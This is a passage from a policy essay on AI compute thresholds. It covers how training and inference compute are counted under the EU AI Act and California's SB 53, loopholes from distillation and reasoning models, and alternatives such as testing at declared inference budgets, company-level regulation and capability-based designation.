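| Training of other weights that the developer merges into the model | Training of separate models that score its answers |
| Any other compute that directly contributes to updating the weights | Training of the parent model used in distillation |

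The 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 covers compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is less clear whether a developer must count the inference used to generate it.

Whether a model is covered can depend on counting the compute used for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trained a model with 37 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek-R1, on 36 trillion tokens, the most data in any of the Commission's worked examples. Pre-training would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. If the developer then used as much compute again for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the model would be covered. Because the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, whether a model near the threshold is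 covered may depend on the estimate.

The exclusion of parent models leaves a large gap. A developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house and use it to teach a smaller one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to count the inference used to generate the private training examples, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent model. Pistillo and Villalobos described this loophole before the guidelines appeared. They suggested covering the smaller model whenever its parent was over the threshold, or lowering the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP for distilled models, because distillation and similar methods can save up to 90% of the compute. They thought regulators could manage this, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024.

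The parent model might also escape attention. Ord notes that the EU's duties depend on a company placing its model on the European market. A company could count its training compute correctly, far exceed the threshold and still keep a very capable model out of view by using it only internally.

### Strong models below the threshold

DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported results of o1, is the best-known model below the EU threshold that comes close to the leading models. Caparelli Piochi adds that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times larger at standard settings. If both models trained on the same amount of data, the smaller one would need a fourteenth of the training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, could beat one trained with 1.4 × 10^25, above it.

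Goemans and colleagues describe a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that matched OpenAI's o3-mini when run with a new inference method. This is an even harder case for training thresholds, because a model of that size would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, over ten times as many as any model in the Commission's examples. No training threshold near the present ones would cover it.

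It is much harder to say which of the strongest models of 2026 are below 10^25 FLOP, because developers rarely publish the totals. Some companies clearly have far less compute than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came only about six months after a comparable American model, which suggests the company used its compute very efficiently. But annual spending also covers experiments and customer use, so it doesn't show which side of the threshold GLM-5.2 is on.

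Tens of other models are expected to cross the threshold. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold may therefore cover too many models and still miss some capable ones.

A strong model below the training compute threshold is evidence for counting inference compute only if inference compute made it strong. Such models are often cited as evidence, but most comparisons change several things at once, which makes the effect of inference hard to isolate.

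| Comparison | What differs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| One gpt-oss model at low and high effort | Reasoning length | Effect of inference |
| Qwen3-4B with and without the new method | How the model runs | Effect of inference |
| The two gpt-oss models at the same token budget | Size and training compute | Effect of a larger training run |
| A 32-billion-parameter model taught by R1, or trained without R1's examples | Training method and data | Mostly the effect of distillation |
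| Old and new models at the same token budget | Training methods, data and often compute | Effect of better or larger training |
| DeepSeek-R1 and o1 | Almost everything | Only that a model below the threshold can compete |

There is strong evidence that better training has improved models. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models scored higher than older ones at the same number of tokens, which extra inference can't explain. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a critical essay from 2024, points out that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks, though GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. Reasoning models had only just appeared by then, so most of that progress probably came from better data and training methods.

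When DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, it used at most 2.5 times as many tokens. At the usual exchange rates between inference and training compute, that is equivalent to at most about 2.5 times as much training compute. If Gemini 3's training run was ten times larger, which nobody outside Google can confirm, something other than the extra tokens must have made up most of the difference.

This weakens the case for an inference threshold. If a model performs well with ordinary amounts of inference because its developer trained it well, its users won't need unusual amounts, and an inference threshold will miss it just as a training threshold did. An inference threshold would help with cases like the Qwen3 example, where the extra capability depends on how someone runs the model. But that model is small enough to run on modest hardware, where monitoring is hardest in practice.

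### Ord's revision and the case for keeping thresholds

Ord became less pessimistic about training thresholds during 2025. In February, he wrote that scaling inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm" of governance by training compute, in a passage titled "Breaking the strategy of AI governance via compute thresholds". In October, he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such measures, and he replaced "Breaking" in the title with "Complicate".

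Both versions rely on the study by Villalobos and Atkinson and use the same illustration, so the evidence on exchange rates doesn't explain the change. The October version adds an argument that a weaker link between training compute and capability isn't a sufficient reason to abandon thresholds. The argument rests partly on two points already mentioned, that the most capable systems will probably still have large training runs and that inference scaling has plateaus. Ord also points out that thresholds let regulators concentrate on a few systems without regulating the great majority, and that no workable alternative has replaced them.

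The results for the two gpt-oss models support the first of these reasons, and the GPQA results suggest that the example of 10^24 becoming 10^27 was too pessimistic for ordinary reasoning tasks. But all of this concerns which models are strongest, and a model can be dangerous without being among the strongest. If some fixed level of ability is enough to help a person make a biological weapon, the largest models will reach it first. Smaller models will follow as training methods improve, and extra inference will get them there sooner, even though the largest models could still be ahead.

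Whether training thresholds catch enough depends on what they are for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence, treats them as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do, and argues that governments should use them to find new dangers early. If tests on the models above the threshold found nothing, governments could raise it for the next generation. Without a first filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. Measures such as the number of users would come too late, because nobody can count users before release.

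Hyperdimensional describes how a fixed threshold gradually covers more small companies as computing gets cheaper. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, it also exempts models that can do what only the largest could do a few years earlier. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* explicitly leaves this problem aside and defends thresholds only as a way to notice a danger when it first appears. By Ord's account, heavy inference makes thresholds somewhat less useful for this, because a smaller model may be the first to reach a dangerous level of ability on a few tasks. The larger problem comes later, when a government already knows which ability is dangerous but the models that have it are too small for the threshold to cover.

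## Other ways to take account of inference

Even if an inference threshold would work badly, a model may still become dangerous when someone runs it for long enough. The objections to a threshold are stronger if another rule can address that danger with less burden. Legislatures could require developers to test models at large inference budgets, or require companies to declare the largest budget they offer. They could also regulate the company instead of the model, or regulate any model that scores highly enough on capability tests.

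### Testing at large budgets before release

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part that deals with systemic risk, so it mostly concerns models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers who sign it accept that a risk assessment should consider how much compute people are likely to have when they run the model. They also accept more specific duties:

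- Their tests must draw out the model's abilities with the best current methods, such as adjusting the inference compute.
- Their testers must get at least as much out of the model as the people who might misuse it could, and must test it with tools and software like those its customers are likely to use.
- They must give the testers enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- Between full assessments, they must run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by inference compute.
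- They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if something, such as an increase in inference compute, materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable.

A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish a new risk assessment before offering it on the market. A company that wanted to sell ten times as much reasoning per answer might therefore have to reassess the model first. The Code already contains a kind of inference trigger, which depends on what the developer offers, so nobody has to monitor customers.

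The Code gives no figure in tokens or FLOP, so each developer has to decide who might misuse its model and how much they could spend. A developer that prepares for criminals with $10,000 will test very differently from one that prepares for a state with $10 million.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code with the reported practices of eight developers. Those practices include flexible token limits in tests of cyberattack skills. In some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model had five attempts at each task and passed if any succeeded.

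A test of five attempts can easily miss a rare ability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.2% of its attempts, it has only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent and the person can recognise a correct answer. Even after 300 failures in a row, the model's success rate could still be about 1%, and at least one of 1,000 attempts would then almost certainly succeed.

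A developer that measures success at one, ten and a hundred times the ordinary inference budget can estimate success at a thousand times. Goemans and colleagues think such forecasts are especially promising for inference because researchers have begun to find scaling laws for it.

But a forecast holds only for the way the developer ran the model in tests, and that can change after release. The developer may raise the limit on reasoning, a customer may build an agent that calls the model hundreds of times, or someone may publish a better harness, like the one that raised GPT-6 Astra's scores. A test result describes the weights, the harness and the budget together, so it goes out of date when any of them changes.

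Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques, and then retest models already in use. The Code requires developers to monitor models after release and, with some exceptions, to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also update a report sooner if they learn of something important, which matters because a new harness can spread in days.

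The burden falls on a few developers who can afford it. The rule's main gap is that it leaves out most models below the training threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3 model. Retesting is also less useful for open-weight models, because a developer that discovers a danger after release can warn people but can't take back their copies.

Some companies have also not signed the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among those that signed, while Meta did not. The European Commission explains that a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models.

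### Declaring the largest budget

Caparelli Piochi would make it easier for regulators to see whether a test matched the product. His proposal has three parts, which he thinks the EU could add to the Code as technical annexes:

- A company that offers a model declares the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call. Regulators check the figure against signed technical specifications and logs.
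- The developer tests for dangerous capabilities at that largest budget.
- For high-risk applications, the company logs the model's full reasoning and gives auditors access on request. It also discloses features of the model or its training that make the written reasoning less reliable as a record.

The declaration takes little effort and is useful mainly together with the tests. If a developer tested a model with 50,000 tokens of reasoning and sells it with a limit of 500,000, a regulator can see from the two numbers that the test didn't cover the product. Under the current Code, the regulator would depend more on the developer to notice the problem and report it.

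A budget for each call leaves out most of what an agent does. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the training threshold. The model looks safe when testers try it alone at an ordinary budget. As an agent, it repeatedly searches a target for weaknesses, tries attacks and looks up newly published flaws, and each new call can use the full declared budget again.

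A company that runs the whole agent could declare a limit for each job instead. That doesn't work when customers write their own harnesses, because the company sees only separate calls and has no obvious maximum to declare.

Caparelli Piochi accepts that budget declarations work only where a company controls the machines that run the model. For open-weight models, he proposes that developers disclose the information in the model card, the document that describes a model at release. A model card could usefully list test scores at several budgets, but it couldn't limit anyone's budget because each operator decides how long to run the model.

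He also accepts that the proposal doesn't cover distillation. A distilled model may perform well without heavy inference, so its declared budget would look harmless. To address this, he would separately require developers to disclose where a model's abilities came from. That would help with developers who openly distil their own models, but a developer that had copied a rival's model without permission would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

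The logging requirement is the least ready of the three reforms. Caparelli Piochi says that logs are valuable only if the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer, and that researchers are still working on how to ensure this, though he argues that none of his reforms depends on a research breakthrough. Logging is also the only reform that intrudes on customers, because a model's reasoning often repeats what the customer asked. Limiting it to high-risk applications would spare most customers.

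### Regulating the company

A law that applied to a company's whole AI operation would not require measuring inference compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that American law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses.

Reasoning models are an important part of the case for regulating AI companies rather than individual models. OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, yet it outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. The later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in the same subjects. A rule that applies to individual models could miss both, but one that applies to OpenAI would cover everything the company builds. It would also cover a system in which dozens of small models work in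 parallel.

Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that a law could also use spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce the most advanced systems. This group should change more slowly than the models, so legislators would not have to revise the trigger as often.

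Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify the duties. Companies could be required to report regularly on major new capabilities in any model they are training, storing or deploying, and to report large changes as they happen. A company that decided to give an existing model 100 times as much reasoning would have to report this if a substantial gain in capability was likely. Nobody would need to decide whether the change had created a new model. Goemans and colleagues similarly suggest company policies that require extra review before a model is deployed with extended reasoning.

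The regulator would need to see the company's accounts and some of its internal procedures. This would intrude on the company but not on its customers' privacy. The regulator could also ask about dangers that no test of a released model would reveal, such as poor protection of research secrets or risky internal use.

A company might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Splitting a billion-dollar research programme is much harder to hide than submitting one agent's job as five separate jobs.

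Some American states already consider a company's size. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue test. However, SB 53 combines revenue with training compute, as Ord notes, so the revenue test narrows the law. A rich company that trained only models below 10^26 FLOP and ran them for a very long time would still fall outside it. A revenue test can also miss a start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing yet, while a test of research spending would catch it.

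The more serious objection is that any test of company size misses small developers. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a company could pay for about 140 training runs at the EU threshold before its spending reached $1 billion. Research costs much more than the final training runs, but a company could still stay under the trigger and release models that the EU regulates.

A size test also misses people who only use models, such as a criminal group that downloads open weights and has no research budget. It also misses many companies that build harnesses around other developers' models, although Goemans and colleagues think such a company should share responsibility when its system is much more capable than the model inside it. They add that company-level rules work poorly for open-weight models in general, and that licensing could favour established firms.

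Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They say rules for large companies might not be enough if models well behind the leading ones could help many people make biological weapons. They don't have a very good answer for the models those rules wouldn't cover. Strict limits on who may possess or use them would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. They would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models for defence.

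### Measuring capability directly

The EU AI Act already makes capability the basic test for systemic risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk's account of Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if technical evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer whose model meets the test must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception.

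The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 members (The Brussels Times, *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*). After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists examples of what the Commission should consider, including the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Inference compute isn't among the examples, but it can affect the capabilities the Commission must judge. If a model like DeepSeek-R1 matched the leading systems because it reasoned for longer, the Commission could designate it even though its training compute was below the threshold.

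This makes designation a better answer to Ord's worry than a test of company size, but the Act's definition limits it. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small model that can help someone make a weapon may be far less capable than those models overall. As the leading models improve, a fixed level of dangerous ability falls further below the standard. The Commission can also consider a model's reach, but a dangerous model may have few users.

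The Commission would also have to choose an inference budget for its tests. If a model fails a task with $1 of inference and succeeds with $1,000, the result depends on the budget. A capability trigger therefore needs tests at several budgets, as the Code does, and its results go out of date for the same reasons.

Somebody must also decide which models to test. Full evaluations would be slow even for the 201 models that Epoch AI had identified at about 10^23 FLOP or more. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods, and every developer it covers must consider four named risks. One team spending 20 days on each risk for each of the 201 models would need 16,080 days, or about 73 years at 220 working days a year. A regulator could reuse its tests and work much faster, but it couldn't examine every model this way.

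Developers could do the testing themselves, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, companies may avoid investigating or disclosing such abilities. A training compute threshold doesn't create this problem, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it tests anything.

A capability trigger therefore works best after a simple first filter, such as a training threshold. Quick automated benchmarks could add some of the smaller models that training thresholds miss. The Code already uses benchmarks similarly. A developer can avoid some duties by showing, among other things, that a new model scores no higher than a model the developer has already assessed as safe. A regulator could run such benchmarks with an ordinary amount of inference compute and with a hundred times that amount, then fully test only the models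 that came close to a dangerous level.

The Commission may have a greater need to find and designate models below the training threshold if the EU raises it, because more of the capable models would then fall below it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and suggest that the Commission update the threshold and explore others based on capability.

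Open-weight models are easier to examine in one respect, because a regulator can download and test them without the developer's permission. It can then warn the public and impose duties on the developer. But it can't recall copies already downloaded, and it may struggle to enforce duties on a developer abroad.

### The alternatives compared

The table compares these rules with an inference threshold that would make providers and operators report heavy use.

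| Rule | Burden | Intrusion | False alarms | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at several budgets | Large developers pay for more tests | Little for customers | Few, and each costs mainly a reassessment | Covers large models at release, but can't control later use |
| Declared budget | Companies that offer models report a limit and test at it | Little, except where they log reasoning | Few, since a high limit leads only to tests | Disclosure in the model card |
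| Company size | A few large companies report on all their work | High for the companies, little for customers | Few, though some large companies may pose little risk | Covers releases by large companies only |
| Measured capability | Developers and regulators pay for tests | Little for customers | Few if the tests are good | Regulators can test any public model, but can't recall it |
| Inference threshold | Providers, hosts and heavy users report or answer questions | From billing totals to the content of prompts | Very many | Covers use on rented chips, and on owned chips only if operators report |

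The four alternatives could be combined. A law could cover large companies, require them to test their models at the inference budgets they declare, and let a regulator designate capable models made by anyone else. The regulator would then know much more about what models can do with heavy inference, and almost no ordinary user would have to file a report.

But none of these rules would reveal a large project by a group that only uses an existing model. Suppose a group downloads an open-weight model and rents 1,000 H100s for a month to look for flaws in other people's software. At 30% of the chips' maximum speed, it could run nearly 80,000 long agent tasks. Because the group has trained no model and offers no service, the rules would not require it to test or declare anything. A regulator may have assessed the model months earlier and still know nothing about the project. The same would be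 true if the group had stolen the weights of a closed model.

An inference threshold could alert a regulator to that project while it was still running. If compute providers had to report any customer who used more than 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, the group would pass the threshold after about 19 days. The provider would need only the customer's identity and chip-hours, and the hospital with eight chips would stay well below the threshold. But the report would not show whether the group was attacking the software or helping to repair it, and the rule could miss a group that spread its rentals across several providers or needed only a few answers.
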